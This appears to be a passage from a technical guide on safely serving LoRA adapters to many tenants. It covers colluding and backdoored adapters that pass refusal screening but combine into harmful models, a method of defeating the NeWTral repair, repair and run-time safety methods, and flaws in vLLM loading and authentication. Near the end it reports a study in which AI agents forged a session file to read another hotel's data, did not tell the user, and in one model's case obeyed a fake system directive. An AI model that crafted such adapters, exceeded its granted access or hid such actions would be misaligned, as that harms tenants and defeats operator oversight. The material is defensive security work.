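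The attack works only if somebody loads both adapters. Ding imagines an attacker who publishes them in a public library and recommends using them together. On a multi-tenant service, a malicious tenant wouldn't have to persuade anybody, because it could submit both adapters itself and combine them after each had passed screening. Inspecting the weights may not reveal the attack either. Ding scored the adapters by comparing their weight changes with a "safe" direction, and the colluding ones mostly scored between a harmless adapter and a harmful one, without a clear gap.

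Two other studies found the same kind of failure. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), whole models that were safe separately gave harmful answers to up to 85.4% of requests after merging. In *LoRango* (2026), an attack on image generators succeeded 2.8–4.6% of the time with one adapter and about 98% with a matched pair.

Combination can also spread the harm from one bad adapter. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker can train one backdoored adapter and merge it with many useful ones without further training. The merged adapters keep both the useful skill and the backdoor. Li and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct in their 2026 survey of fine-tuning security. Refusals fell from 98–99% to 9–10% after the merge, while accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions fell by only about one point.

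That test used 99 harmful prompts and a keyword grader, so the exact rates are rough, but grading errors could not easily explain such a large drop. The survey also tested a small Llama model, which refused only 0–2% of the prompts before the merge, so the merge could hardly lower its refusal rate. Unlike Ding's pair, this combination contained an adapter that was harmful from the start, which good screening might have caught. A provider that accepts adapters already merged by tenants can't examine the parts separately, so it should ask what went into each file.

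### Counting the combinations

A provider with many adapters can't practically test every pair in advance. With n adapters there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 adapters make 49,995,000 pairs. They also make about 167 billion sets of three. Ding's experiments included colluding groups of three and four, so a provider shouldn't assume that a larger set is safe because its pairs are.

The number depends heavily on which combinations the service permits. The table assumes that testing one pair takes a minute on one machine, which is optimistic.

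| What the provider permits | Pairs to test | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of 10,000 adapters | 49,995,000 | 95 years |
| Two adapters from the same tenant, with 1,000 tenants owning ten each | 45,000 | 31 days |
| One shared adapter with each of 10,000 tenant adapters | 10,000 | 7 days |

Forbidding combinations of different tenants' adapters removes 99.9% of the pairs, and few tenants would miss them. But a malicious tenant can still submit both adapters in a colluding pair, so the remaining pairs need testing.

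Researchers are also trying to predict from the adapters themselves which ones will merge well. Reliable predictions could help a provider decide what to test first. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) warns that merging can weaken a model's refusals. It recommends reporting the worst result across tasks as well as the average, and having a person decide whether to deploy.

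### How often tenants need combinations

The best production data come from image generation. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* analysed 68,195 processing records from a commercial service run by Alibaba, collected over 24 days in late 2024. Of these, 77.7% used no adapter, 20.7% used one and 1.6% used several. Only 7% of the records with an adapter had more than one.

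The combinations were also repetitive. The 274 adapters that appeared at least ten times could have formed 37,401 pairs, but only 68 pairs recurred. In 85.8% of multi-adapter requests, every pair was one of these 68. A short list of approved combinations would therefore have covered most of these requests. The list would have to include sets of three or more adapters, since 31% of multi-adapter requests used them.

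Past combinations also seem to predict later ones fairly well. The researchers used 80% of the multi-adapter requests to list each adapter's ten most frequent partners, and these lists covered about 94% of the pairs in the other 20%. They split the requests at random because the records had no dates, so a list would probably become outdated faster than this result suggests.

Text services may combine adapters less often than image services do. People who generate images often use two adapters because they want a subject in a particular style, while a tenant with a customer-service assistant may never need a second. Some text engines don't allow combinations. For example, vLLM allows one adapter per prompt, according to its documentation. A text provider can count its own requests for combined adapters over a few weeks before deciding how much testing to pay for.

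### Approving by list

On this evidence, the sensible default is one adapter per request. A tenant that needs to combine adapters asks the provider, which tests the combination. The server accepts only combinations on an approved list.

Each entry on the list should record the following:

- the fingerprints of the base model and every adapter
- the weight given to each adapter
- the merging method
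- the tenants that may use the combination.

The weights scale each adapter's change just as α does, and Predibase's example uses weights of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.7. A test at one setting doesn't show that other settings are safe, so a service should fix the weights at the approved values instead of letting each request choose them. It should also reject negative weights unless it has tested them, because they reverse an adapter's change.

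The server should reject an unapproved combination with an error. Quietly dropping one of the adapters would leave the user with a model that the tenant didn't choose. Similarly, vLLM supports default adapters for images, audio and other media, but applies none of them if a prompt contains several kinds of media that each have a default adapter. A tenant whose adapter makes the model more careful would lose that protection without warning.

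The provider tests a combination for refusals the same way it tests a single adapter, by comparing it with the base model. Suppose the provider allows the refusal rate to fall by at most 3 percentage points. Two adapters that each lower it by 2 points are within the limit separately, but together they lower it by 4 even if their effects only add. Comparing the pair with one of its adapters would hide this, because the comparison would show only the 2-point drop from the other adapter. Testing each adapter alone on the same requests is still useful for detecting interactions. If the pair lowers the refusal rate by 15 points and each adapter alone lowers it by 2, the adapters interact, and the provider should ask the tenant how it chose the pair.

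A tenant that always uses the same two adapters can turn them into one. If the software first multiplies each B by its scale and weight, it can place B₁ and B₂ side by side and stack A₁ on top of A₂. The product of the two larger matrices is then exactly the weighted sum of the original corrections. Two rank-16 adapters become one rank-32 adapter, with its own fingerprint, which can go through ordinary screening and run on an engine that accepts only one adapter per request. The provider should test the file that the software actually produced, because some merging methods give a different result. Adding the B matrices and the A matrices separately, for example, gives

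(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

and neither original adapter contained the last two terms.

Approval lapses when any part of the combination changes. A provider that applies a shared house-style adapter alongside 200 tenants' adapters therefore has to run 200 new tests for every new version of the shared adapter. The provider can keep each tenant on the old version until that tenant's combination passes with the new one.

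## Repairing an unsafe adapter or adding a safety adapter

There are alternatives to rejecting an adapter that fails the refusal test but still does its job well. The tenant can retrain it with examples of safe behaviour, the provider can edit the finished weights, or the server can apply a second adapter that makes the model's responses safer. A repaired adapter is a new file, so it has to pass the refusal test. It also has to pass the tenant's own accuracy test, because a repair can make an adapter safe by removing what it learned.

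### Retraining with safety examples

The most dependable repair is to retrain the adapter on the tenant's data mixed with harmful requests and safe answers to them. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, did this for seven models and eight professional fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. The attack success rate was 69.8% for adapters trained only on data from the field and 1.4% for those trained on the mixture. Adapters trained on the mixture were, on average, 2.8 percentage points less accurate on questions from the field. The base models had no refusal training, so the safety examples had to teach refusal from scratch. A provider with a safety-trained base model only has to preserve its refusals, which is probably easier.

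The number of safety examples mixed into the training data matters. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) added ten to training sets of very different sizes. When Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on 100 openly harmful examples, the ten safety examples cut the attack success rate from 95.8% to 1.2%. When it trained on about 50,000 harmless Alpaca examples, they cut the rate only from 86.7% to 80.0%. Ten examples are 0.02% of the Alpaca set, while the earlier work that introduced this method used 3%, which would have been about 1,500 examples. The weak Alpaca result is therefore little evidence of how well mixing works at a sensible proportion. Ao and colleagues also got poor results from the method on Gemma-7B, where the rate rose from 70.5% to 76.6%.

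Other methods change how the adapter trains instead of adding safe answers to its data. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these, SaLoRA and AlignGuard-LoRA, on two models. Only one of the four combinations produced a safer adapter than ordinary LoRA training did, and that adapter still had an attack success rate of 40.6%.

Mixing is difficult in practice because one party must hold both sets of data at once. The tenant has the task data, and the provider usually has the better safety data. If the tenant uploads its data to the provider's training service, the provider can choose the mixture and check that the training used it. A hospital or bank may not be allowed to upload its data. In that case, the provider can give the tenant a safety set to train with, but cannot directly confirm that the tenant used it. The provider should also keep its test requests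 out of that set, or the adapter may learn to refuse those requests and few others. Retraining is impossible if the tenant has deleted its data or bought the adapter from somebody else.

### How Safe LoRA edits the weights

Safe LoRA needs two versions of the base model, one from before safety training and one from after, but no training data. Many developers of open models release both versions. If only the safety-trained version is available, the provider can fine-tune a copy of it on harmful examples and use that as the unsafe version. Hsu and colleagues found that this worked about equally well.

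The method handles each matrix that the adapter changes separately. Write ΔW for the adapter's correction to that matrix.

1. **Subtract.** V = W_aligned − W_unaligned records what safety training changed.
2. **Build the operator.** C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. **Compare.** The software computes CΔW and its cosine similarity to ΔW, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.
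4. **Replace or keep.** If the similarity is below a threshold τ, CΔW replaces ΔW. Otherwise ΔW stays as it was.

Because CBA = (CB)A, the software can store the result by changing only B, and the adapter keeps its rank.

Hsu and colleagues call this a projection, but C also shrinks the update. Suppose V has a strong direction with singular value 1 and a weak one with singular value 0.1. Then ‖V‖ is about 1.005, and C multiplies the strong direction by about 0.995 and the weak one by about 0.01. An update with components 0.1 and 1 in these directions becomes one with components of roughly 0.1 and 0.01. The similarity between the original and new updates is about 0.2, so with a threshold of 0.35 Safe LoRA replaces the original with the new one, which is a tenth as large. An update with components 1 and 1 has a similarity of about 0.71 and stays unchanged.

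The exact projection onto V's columns is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Hsu and colleagues replaced it with C mainly for speed, since the exact projection took 2.17 seconds to compute and C took 0.009. Another reason to avoid the exact projection is that it leaves every update unchanged if V is square and has full rank, because V's columns then span the whole space. Hsu and colleagues report that the exact projection also restored safety, which suggests that their V lacked full rank or that rounding affected the calculation.

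With τ at 0.35, Safe LoRA replaced 7 of the 64 updates in a Llama-2-7B-Chat adapter trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, and the summary score fell from 50.7% to 49.8%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Safe LoRA had to replace updates in about 35% of the layers, and the attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 10.3%. The case closest to an honest tenant was an adapter trained on harmless Alpaca data. Its attack success rate fell from 86.7% to 6.7%, while a general conversation score rose from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10.

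They also tried an adapter trained on only the 100 harmful examples, and replaced every update. The attack success rate fell from 95.8% to 3.0%, the same as the original model's, and the conversation score nearly matched the original's too. We would expect this if the edit had removed most of the adapter. That is a good outcome for an adapter with nothing worth keeping, but it doesn't show that Safe LoRA can remove harmful behavior while keeping useful skills. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method might get around it.

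### Removing, merging or shrinking updates

SPLoRA, the pruning method from Ao and colleagues, uses the same V and measures how far each update lies from its projection. It scores each update by comparing that distance with the average across the adapter, then deletes the highest-scoring updates, ten in the main experiments. Because the score depends on distance, a large update can rank high because of its size as well as its direction. SPLoRA uses the exact projection, so the concern about full rank also applies.

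In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat with dialogue summaries and harmful examples, the attack success rate was 25.3% without repair, 8.6% with Safe LoRA and 6.9% with SPLoRA. SPLoRA's summary score was within 0.2 points of the unrepaired adapter's. Replacing the ten chosen updates with their projections instead of deleting them gave an attack success rate of 6.7%, so the choice barely mattered. The figures should be read with some caution because they come from a keyword grader and one table gives SPLoRA an average harmfulness score of 0.79 on a scale that starts at 1.

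SafeMERGE, a 2025 method from the SafeCOMM team, works on whole layers. According to Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, it finds the layers of a fine-tuned model that deviate most from safe behaviour and merges them with those of a safety-aligned model, so the provider needs to have such a model. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues did not include SafeMERGE in their comparison, so its results can't be compared with the others here.

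CSULoRA, their own method, shrinks updates gradually instead of using a threshold. It keeps only the strongest directions of V, enough to account for 95% of V's squared size, which avoids the full-rank problem. It does this for both the inputs and the outputs of the matrix, and splits the adapter's update into four blocks. One block lies inside the safety-related directions on both sides, two lie inside on one side only, and one lies outside on both. The first block stays as it is. Each of the others is multiplied by

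1 / (1 + E/E_ref)

where E is the block's squared size and E_ref is the squared size of the first block plus 5% of the whole update's. Suppose the first block holds 10% of the total, the mixed blocks 15% each and the outside block 60%. E_ref is then 15%, so CSULoRA halves the mixed blocks and cuts the outside block to a fifth. The software finally rounds the result to the closest update of the original rank.

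Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. On Llama-3.2-3B, repairing the adapter with CSULoRA cut the attack success rate from 60.6% to 1.7%. Training had raised the instruction-following score from 73.6% to 83.0%, and the repair lowered it to 79.2%, which erased 40% of that gain. On Gemma-3-4B, the repair cut the attack success rate from 48.9% to 1.4% and slightly raised the instruction-following score. Attack success was again judged using a list of refusal phrases.

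In the same study, Safe LoRA cut the rate to 4.0% on Gemma, but on Llama the rate was 62.1%, slightly worse than with no repair. A fourth method, RESTA, adds the same safety vector to every adapted model. It cut the rates to 5.2% and 6.5% but left both models worse at following instructions than before training.

### Does one correction fit every field?

Arazzi and colleagues argue that methods like these can't work reliably, because making a medical adapter safe requires a different change from making a legal one safe. They trained two adapters for each of eight fields on Qwen2.5-7B, one with safety data and one without, and subtracted the unsafe adapter from the safe one to get the correction. They compared corrections from different fields one matrix at a time, for 5,488 pairs in total. The mean cosine similarity was 0.028, and every pair fell between -0.30 and 0.30. By comparison, the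 mean between an unsafe adapter and the safe adapter for the same field was 0.207.

This is strong evidence against adding one fixed vector to every adapter, as RESTA does, but much weaker evidence against projection. Safe LoRA adds CΔW − ΔW, which depends on the adapter. Where C shrinks the update to almost nothing, this correction is close to −ΔW, so the corrections for two fields are about as unrelated as the adapters themselves. Arazzi and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.034 between unsafe adapters from different fields. A single fixed projection could therefore produce corrections as unrelated as the ones they found. They accept that their measurement doesn't rule out an operator that covers many directions at once, and V usually covers many.

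The two cosines also measure different things, since 0.207 compares two adapters and 0.028 compares two differences between adapters. A better control would train the same medical adapter several times with different random seeds and compare the resulting corrections. If those corrections were also almost unrelated, the low cosine would reflect the randomness of training rather than the field.

A repair can have a low cosine to the true correction and still change behaviour substantially. One of the repair networks that Arazzi and colleagues built moves adapters in directions with a cosine of only 0.10 to the true correction, yet it lowers the rate of harmful answers by roughly 20 to 50 points. Another moves adapters from all eight fields to nearly the same place, with a cosine of 0.91 between them, which makes them much safer but lowers their accuracy by 23 points on average.

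The results for projection methods vary widely. The table gives the attack success rate in each study.

| Study and model | No repair | Safe LoRA | SPLoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 45.5% | 8.8% | | |
| Ao and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 25.3% | 8.6% | 6.9% | |
| Ao and colleagues, Gemma-7B | 70.5% | 33.6% | 25.6% | |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.6% | 62.1% | 52.3% | 1.7% |
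| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | 48.9% | 4.0% | 50.2% | 1.4% |
| Arazzi and colleagues, average of eight fields | 54.1% | | 46.8% | 43.6% |

Safe LoRA worked on Gemma-3-4B and failed on Llama-3.2-3B, although both adapters learned the same task from the same data. Differences between fields therefore can't explain the result, and the model and the threshold must matter. CSULoRA removed 97% of successful attacks in its original tests but only 19% in the tests on professional fields. The change of fields may explain the drop, but the professional-field adapters also had twice the rank and trained for up to 500 passes through the data instead of 3, so the updates to be repaired may have been very different.

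Arazzi and colleagues also report that Safe LoRA cut the attack success rate only from 71.4% to 53.7%. This is weak evidence against Safe LoRA, because they gave the method the safe adapter for the target field instead of the usual pair of base models, and ran it on a base model that had never learned to refuse.

On balance, fixed projections look unreliable, but the cosine measurement doesn't establish why. A provider can still try one, because it takes little computing time and the refusal test will show whether it worked.

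### Learning the correction from examples

Arazzi and colleagues' alternative, called NeWTral, learns from pairs of unsafe and safe adapters how to turn one into the other. They trained it on eight pairs per field and kept two for testing. It reads the matrices A and B separately and passes each through two networks. One makes small changes that preserve expertise, and the other makes large changes that favour safety. A third network, the router, mixes the two results:

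repaired matrix = (1 − g) × cautious result + g × aggressive result

The router computes g, a number between 0 and 1, from six properties of the matrix, such as its average entry, its overall size and its position in the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, g correlated at 0.85 with the size of the change each matrix needed.

NeWTral reduced the attack success rate across the seven models from about 70% to about 13%, while accuracy fell by 3.7 points. Retraining with safety data reduced attacks further and lost less accuracy, but NeWTral needs neither the tenant's data nor any safety data at the time of repair. The method also carries over to new fields: leaving a field out of its training raised the harmful-answer rate in that field by only 0.7 to 6.7 points, according to one grader.

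It carries over less well to adapters made by other people. On 14 public adapters, coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved and two got worse, by 4 and 6 points. Some of the 14 had been published specifically to remove refusals, and one of these went from 80% harmful answers to 42%, which is still too high for any provider to approve. The networks also accept only rank-32 adapters, while the median public adapter has rank 16. The software can convert other ranks, but Arazzi and colleagues could test this on only one adapter.

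An attacker who has a copy of NeWTral can defeat it. Arazzi and colleagues adjusted an unsafe adapter so that NeWTral's repair would restore the original unsafe version. After repair, the adjusted adapter answered 85.0% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% without the adjustment. The adjustments pointed roughly opposite to NeWTral's correction, with an average cosine of −0.78. A provider could see this pattern only by comparing against the adapter from before the attack, which a malicious tenant won't supply. A provider that trains its own NeWTral should keep it private.

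The main drawback is the work of training it, which requires dozens of adapter pairs for each base model, made with safety data and task data from many fields. The published results are for base models without refusal training, and Arazzi and colleagues say a chat model needs a version trained on its own pairs. A large provider could make those pairs from public data and spread the work over thousands of tenants. For a provider with twenty tenants, retraining the adapters that fail would be simpler.

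### Adding a safety adapter at run time

The provider can also leave the tenant's file alone and add a safety adapter of its own. Always applying it would make the model worse at harmless tasks, so recent designs turn it up only when a request looks harmful. *CLEAR* (2026) does this with a gate, a small network that reads the base model's internal activations for the prompt and produces a number g between 0 and 1. Each matrix with a safety adapter then computes

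Wx + gΔWx

where ΔW is the safety adapter's correction. At g = 0 the model behaves like the base model, and at g = 1 the safety adapter has its full effect. The server computes g once per request, with the safety adapter switched off, and uses it for the whole answer. This means reading the prompt twice.

The researchers trained the gate and the adapter together on about 262,000 harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 32.3% to 0.5%. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.1% to 73.5%, whereas it fell to 66.7% when a safety adapter was always on. But accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.8% to 63.6%, slightly below the result with the adapter always on. On a small Gemma model, false refusals doubled from 4.8% to 9.6%.

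Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, keep the safety adapter outside the base model's own computation. A small network runs beside the model, reads its activations and produces a second set of scores for the next token. The server combines the two sets:

λ × base model's scores + (1 − λ) × safety adapter's scores

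A classifier that reads the same activations sets λ to 1 for requests it labels safe, so the base model alone generates those answers. For other requests, the server can set λ as low as 0, where the safety adapter alone determines the wording.

The test model was Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training. Its score on StrongREJECT, where lower is safer, fell from 0.58 to 0.04. Its conversation score fell from 7.07 to 6.89 out of 10, compared with 6.37 after ordinary safety training with LoRA. The extra computation was under 2%. A larger version, which copies and retrains the model's last two layers, kept the full conversation score but was less safe, at 0.11. StrongREJECT also gives low scores to useless answers, so the conversation score is needed to show that the model hasn't merely become incoherent.

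Neither group's main experiments included a separate tenant adapter. The nearest case is a test in which *CLEAR* started from a model that other researchers had already fine-tuned for safety. The attack success rate fell from 22.5% to 0.5%, but the gate and safety adapter had been trained on that exact model. A provider with a thousand tenants would want to train them once and use them with every tenant's adapter t:

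W₀x + sₜBₜAₜx + gΔWx

This combines adapters, so the result is as uncertain as for any other combination. The safety adapter was trained to correct the plain base model, and its correction may be too weak for a tenant's adapter that makes the model much more compliant. The gate may also give wrong values when the tenant's adapter has changed the activations. The provider could reduce these errors by also switching off the tenant's adapter while it computes g. Cao and colleagues' probes still recognised harmful requests in 138 fine-tuned models, so a gate might work even without this precaution.

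The main experiments also did not include a deliberately harmful adapter. *CLEAR* did test an attacker who could make small changes directly to the activations of a Gemma model. With an extra filter on the activations, the attack succeeded 0% to 18.4% of the time, depending on the layer. An adapter can change activations much more than that test allowed.

A simpler design would turn the tenant's adapter down instead of turning a safety adapter up:

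W₀x + (1 − g)sₜBₜAₜx

At g = 1, the user gets the plain base model, whose refusal rate the provider already knows. The design requires unmerged serving and a reliable gate, and the tenant loses its customisation on flagged requests. Neither paper tests this design, but with it the provider doesn't have to predict how two adapters will interact. Some providers will prefer to detect harmful requests with a separate guard model.

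### Choosing a repair

Retraining is the best choice when the data are available. If they aren't, CSULoRA is worth trying before Safe LoRA or SPLoRA, since it needs the same two base models as they do. In its own paper's tests, it also had the lowest attack success rate of the three on both models tested. The case for it is not strong, because in the tests on professional fields it was only slightly safer than SPLoRA and preserved less of the adapters' expertise. A run-time safety adapter is better used as extra protection than as grounds for approving an adapter that failed.

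None of these methods is a good defense against a malicious tenant. The tests with harmful training data used openly harmful examples and attackers who mostly didn't adapt their attacks to the repair. A refusal test also can't confirm that a repair has removed a backdoor. If screening suggests that a tenant made an adapter harmful on purpose, the provider should reject it.

The studies used different models, requests and graders, so the figures below allow only a rough comparison of the methods. Percentages in the third column are attack success rates.

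| Method | Choose it when | Safety before and after | Effect on the task | Harmful training or adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples in training | One party can hold both the task data and the safety data | 70% to 1% | 2.8 points lower | 96% to 1% after training on 100 harmful examples |
| Safe LoRA | The provider has the base model from before and after safety training | 45% to 9%, but no gain on Llama-3.2-3B | About 1 point lower | 96% to 3%, probably by removing most of the adapter |
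| SPLoRA | As for Safe LoRA | 25% to 7%, but 61% to 52% in another study | Almost none | Tested with 100 harmful examples in 1,100 |
| SafeMERGE | The provider has a safety-aligned model to merge from | Not in these comparisons | Not in these comparisons | Not in these comparisons |
| CSULoRA | As for Safe LoRA | 61% to 2%, but 54% to 44% in another study | 3.8 points lower to 1.4 higher | Tested with 5% harmful examples |
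| NeWTral | Many tenants share a base model and can't retrain | 70% to 13% | 3.7 points lower | 80% to 42% on one public adapter; fails against an attacker who has a copy |
| *CLEAR* | The provider wants extra protection and will test it with each tenant's adapter | 32% to 0.5%, with no tenant adapter | 1.6 points lower in mathematics, 3.1 in general knowledge | Not tested |
| Disentangled Safety Adapters | As for *CLEAR*, when extra computation must stay small | StrongREJECT score 0.58 to 0.04, with no tenant adapter | Conversation score 7.07 to 6.89 | Not tested |

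## Loading, routing and withdrawing adapters

Approval protects a user only if the server applies the approved adapter file to that user's request. Between approval and use, the provider stores the file, registers it, loads it, identifies the tenant making the request, picks an adapter and records the choice. A mistake at any of these steps can give the user an adapter that nobody approved for them.

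### From approved file to loaded adapter

When an adapter passes its tests, the provider records its cryptographic digest, the same kind of fingerprint that screening uses to identify the base model. With a standard method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a different file with the same digest. The configuration file needs a digest too.

Red Hat recommends identifying adapters by digest instead of by a tag such as "latest", since a tag can later point to a different file. It also recommends a private registry. A server that fetches adapters from a public site when it starts will pick up any changes to those files, even if the provider has deployed nothing new.

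The registry entry links the digest to what the approval covered:

- the tenant that may use the adapter
- the digest of the base model
- the server settings used in the tests
- the test results, and whether the approval still stands.

The same adapter file can behave differently on two servers if their settings differ. The serving engine vLLM has an option that applies adapters only to the matrices the operator lists. The option is presented as a way to tune performance, but leaving out some of an adapter's corrections produces a model that the refusal test didn't cover. Another option lets one server accept two file layouts for mixture-of-experts adapters. The operator declares the layout and vLLM doesn't check it, so a wrong declaration produces garbage output without any error. Running a few prompts with known answers after every load would catch this.

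The loader should recompute the digest from the same read-only copy that the server will open. If it checks a file in shared storage and the server reads that file later, somebody could replace it in between. An intruder could also bypass the check through vLLM's cache directories. According to vLLM's *Security*, the engine loads their contents without verifying them, and some of the formats can run code. Only the serving process should be able to write to these directories.

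### Loading while the server runs

An operator can list the approved adapters when vLLM starts, or let it load others while it is running. Run-time loading is off by default. To turn it on, the operator has to enable LoRA and set the environment variable VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING. vLLM warns that run-time loading is not secure and should not be used in deployments that untrusted clients can reach. Red Hat's test of a backdoored adapter showed that a caller with access to the loading endpoint could load an adapter, use it and unload it, leaving no file behind and little in the log except successful requests.

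Software that manages many vLLM servers often needs the setting anyway. The adapter rollout guide for llm-d, an open-source system for running vLLM on a cluster, enables it, and AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading* lists it as a prerequisite. Without it, servers have to restart whenever a tenant submits a new adapter, which is awkward with a thousand tenants. Red Hat says the setting must never be used in production, while vLLM permits it for operators who need it, provided that only trusted administrators can reach the loading endpoints. A large provider could meet that condition with a small internal service that accepts a registry entry, checks the digest and calls the endpoint, while the network blocks every other caller.

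vLLM can also load adapters in response to ordinary requests. As vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* explains, a request for an adapter that isn't loaded makes the plugin search for it in storage. Anybody who can write to the storage directory can then put an adapter into service by requesting it by name. If the operator has set up several plugins, vLLM takes the first match, so a file in one location can displace an approved file of the same name in another. Operators can write their own plugin, and a safe one would look up the name in the registry and refuse anything without a valid approval.

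In-place reloading replaces an adapter's weights but keeps its name. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where training constantly changes the weights. In production, two requests for the same name can then get different adapters, only one of which passed the tests. The provider should forbid in-place reloading and give every version its own name, preferably one that includes part of the digest.

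### Files that escaped a pin

Operators often pin a model to a reviewed revision, meaning a fixed version in a repository such as Hugging Face. In 2026 it emerged that vLLM didn't apply the pin to every file. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code, weights* explains that a pinned server could still fetch the newest version of some secondary files. For Kimi-Audio, a speech model, vLLM applied the pin to the main weights but not to the component that processes sound. Other affected files included image processors and, in some cases, program code.

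The advisory doesn't report any exploitation of the flaw, which the developers have since fixed. MITRE's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) rates it as medium severity, 6.5 out of 10. Before the fix, a change to one of these files could alter a model's behaviour without any change to the operator's settings. Returning to an earlier revision might not have restored the earlier behaviour, and audit records might have described a model that the server wasn't running.

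The affected files belonged to base models, but an adapter's approval depends on the base model staying the same. The provider should therefore download every file once, record a digest for each, and run the server without access to the public repository. A missing file then causes a visible failure instead of a silent download.

Corgea lists a later flaw as high severity because the request itself could choose the code revision and so run code on the server. vLLM now rejects such per-request settings unless the operator has declared its clients trusted.

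### Why an API key doesn't choose the adapter

vLLM can require an API key, a secret string that callers send with each request. The key protects addresses that start with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere, which include the ones for loading and unloading adapters. Other addresses on the same server stay open. One of them, /invocations, leads to the same inference functions as the protected addresses, so a caller without a key could presumably use any loaded adapter. Another can change the model's weights, and others can pause the server or cancel running requests. The remedy is a reverse proxy, a server in front of vLLM that passes on only the kinds of request the provider has approved.

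The key has also failed to protect the addresses it was supposed to cover. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a critical flaw that let callers use the interface without the key. The flaw affected versions from 0.3.0 up to 0.22.0, which fixed it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) says outside auditors found the flaw while reading the source code.

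Even a working key doesn't separate tenants who share it, because it shows only that the caller has the key. The caller then names an adapter in the request's model field, and vLLM's list of models names every loaded adapter. Tenant 1 can copy the name of tenant 2's adapter and try to extract what that adapter memorised from private training data. A user whose own tenant has a strict adapter can pick a more permissive one, such as one the provider approved only for a hospital's staff.

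Giving each tenant a different key helps only if the system checks which adapters each key allows. The vLLM project states that its software provides no isolation between tenants that share a server process, and recommends running a separate instance for each tenant behind a gateway that authenticates callers. Running separate instances loses the savings from sharing a base model, so a provider that wants those savings has to rely on the gateway.

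For each request, the gateway should verify a signed token and read the tenant's identity from it. It should then find that tenant's approved adapter in the registry and write the adapter's name into the request, replacing any name the client supplied. Some existing products already verify tokens. For example, Red Hat's *Enabling authentication and authorization for an LLM inference service* describes a service that rejects any request without a valid token. The network must also block every route to vLLM that bypasses the gateway.

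### Where the tenant's identity comes from

Letting the client name the tenant can be unsafe even if the system checks that the choice is allowed. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with AI agents that read data from a commercial hotel-management system. The risk is a version of the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which a program with broad permissions uses them for someone who shouldn't benefit from them. Language models are especially prone to this because they receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an outsider can steer a model's requests through an email or document it processes.

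In the experiment, the agent acted for a user who was entitled to see data for three hotels but was working on one. The conventional version of the tool took a hotel number as a parameter, and the server checked that the user was entitled to that hotel's data. In 41 trials, the agent received a plausible request to fetch another hotel's figures for comparison. It tried to do so in 26 of them, and the server supplied the data every time. The check worked as designed, but it couldn't take account of which hotel the task concerned. In the other 15 trials, three versions of GPT-5.6 declined to make the call.

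Baig and colleagues then removed the hotel number from the tool and took it from the session. In 56 trials with the same request, no call that named another hotel succeeded. But in 12 trials the agent got the data by forging the session file, a plain-text file it could write to. Eleven of these trials used Gemini agents and one used an older GPT model, and none of the agents told the user. In seven of the 12, the agent edited the original file, and the researchers' first detector missed all seven because it looked only for a different file path.

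The deployed hotel system carries the user's permissions in a signed token instead of such a file, and an agent can't forge the token without the signing key. In tests, the system refused all seven missing, expired or falsified credentials. The redesign must therefore prevent the client both from naming the tenant in the request and from altering the credential that tells the server which tenant it is.

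A written instruction never to fetch another hotel's data also prevented leaks in all 33 trials that used it. But that result is consistent with a leak rate of up to 10%, and the protection depends on the model's behavior. When a fake system directive ordered the agent to fetch the data through the conventional tool, the older GPT model complied in all 18 trials, while the GPT-5.6 models complied in none of 15. A provider that relies on the model to refuse would have to repeat these tests with each new release.

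The study covered data tools on one system, not adapters, so its rates don't indicate how often adapter requests go wrong. But the same mistake is easy to make with adapters. Suppose a marketing agency runs assistants for three clients, each with its own adapter, under one account. If the gateway checks only that the agency may use an adapter, client 1's assistant can use client 2's adapter. The gateway should issue a separate token for each client's sessions and use that token to select the adapter. If the assistant can run code, the credential used to issue these tokens must be stored where the assistant can't reach it.

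Baig and colleagues also describe two smaller hazards that a gateway could share. First, their software originally accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, and converted them to ordinary numbers, so group names that looked different to an administrator could refer to the same tenant. It now accepts only one spelling of each number. Second, a reused database connection may still have the previous user's permissions. A gateway that keeps its connections to vLLM open should similarly determine the tenant again for each request.

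### Adapters as access boundaries

Some organisations use adapters to control who can draw on confidential knowledge. In *Secure LLM inference*, Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues describe IBM's secure-inference project, which divides a company's data into areas such as finance and engineering and trains one adapter on each. A gateway verifies the user's token and checks their role against a policy before the request reaches the model. In their example, an engineer who asks for database code gets an answer from the engineering adapter, while a contractor who asks the same question gets general advice from the base model.

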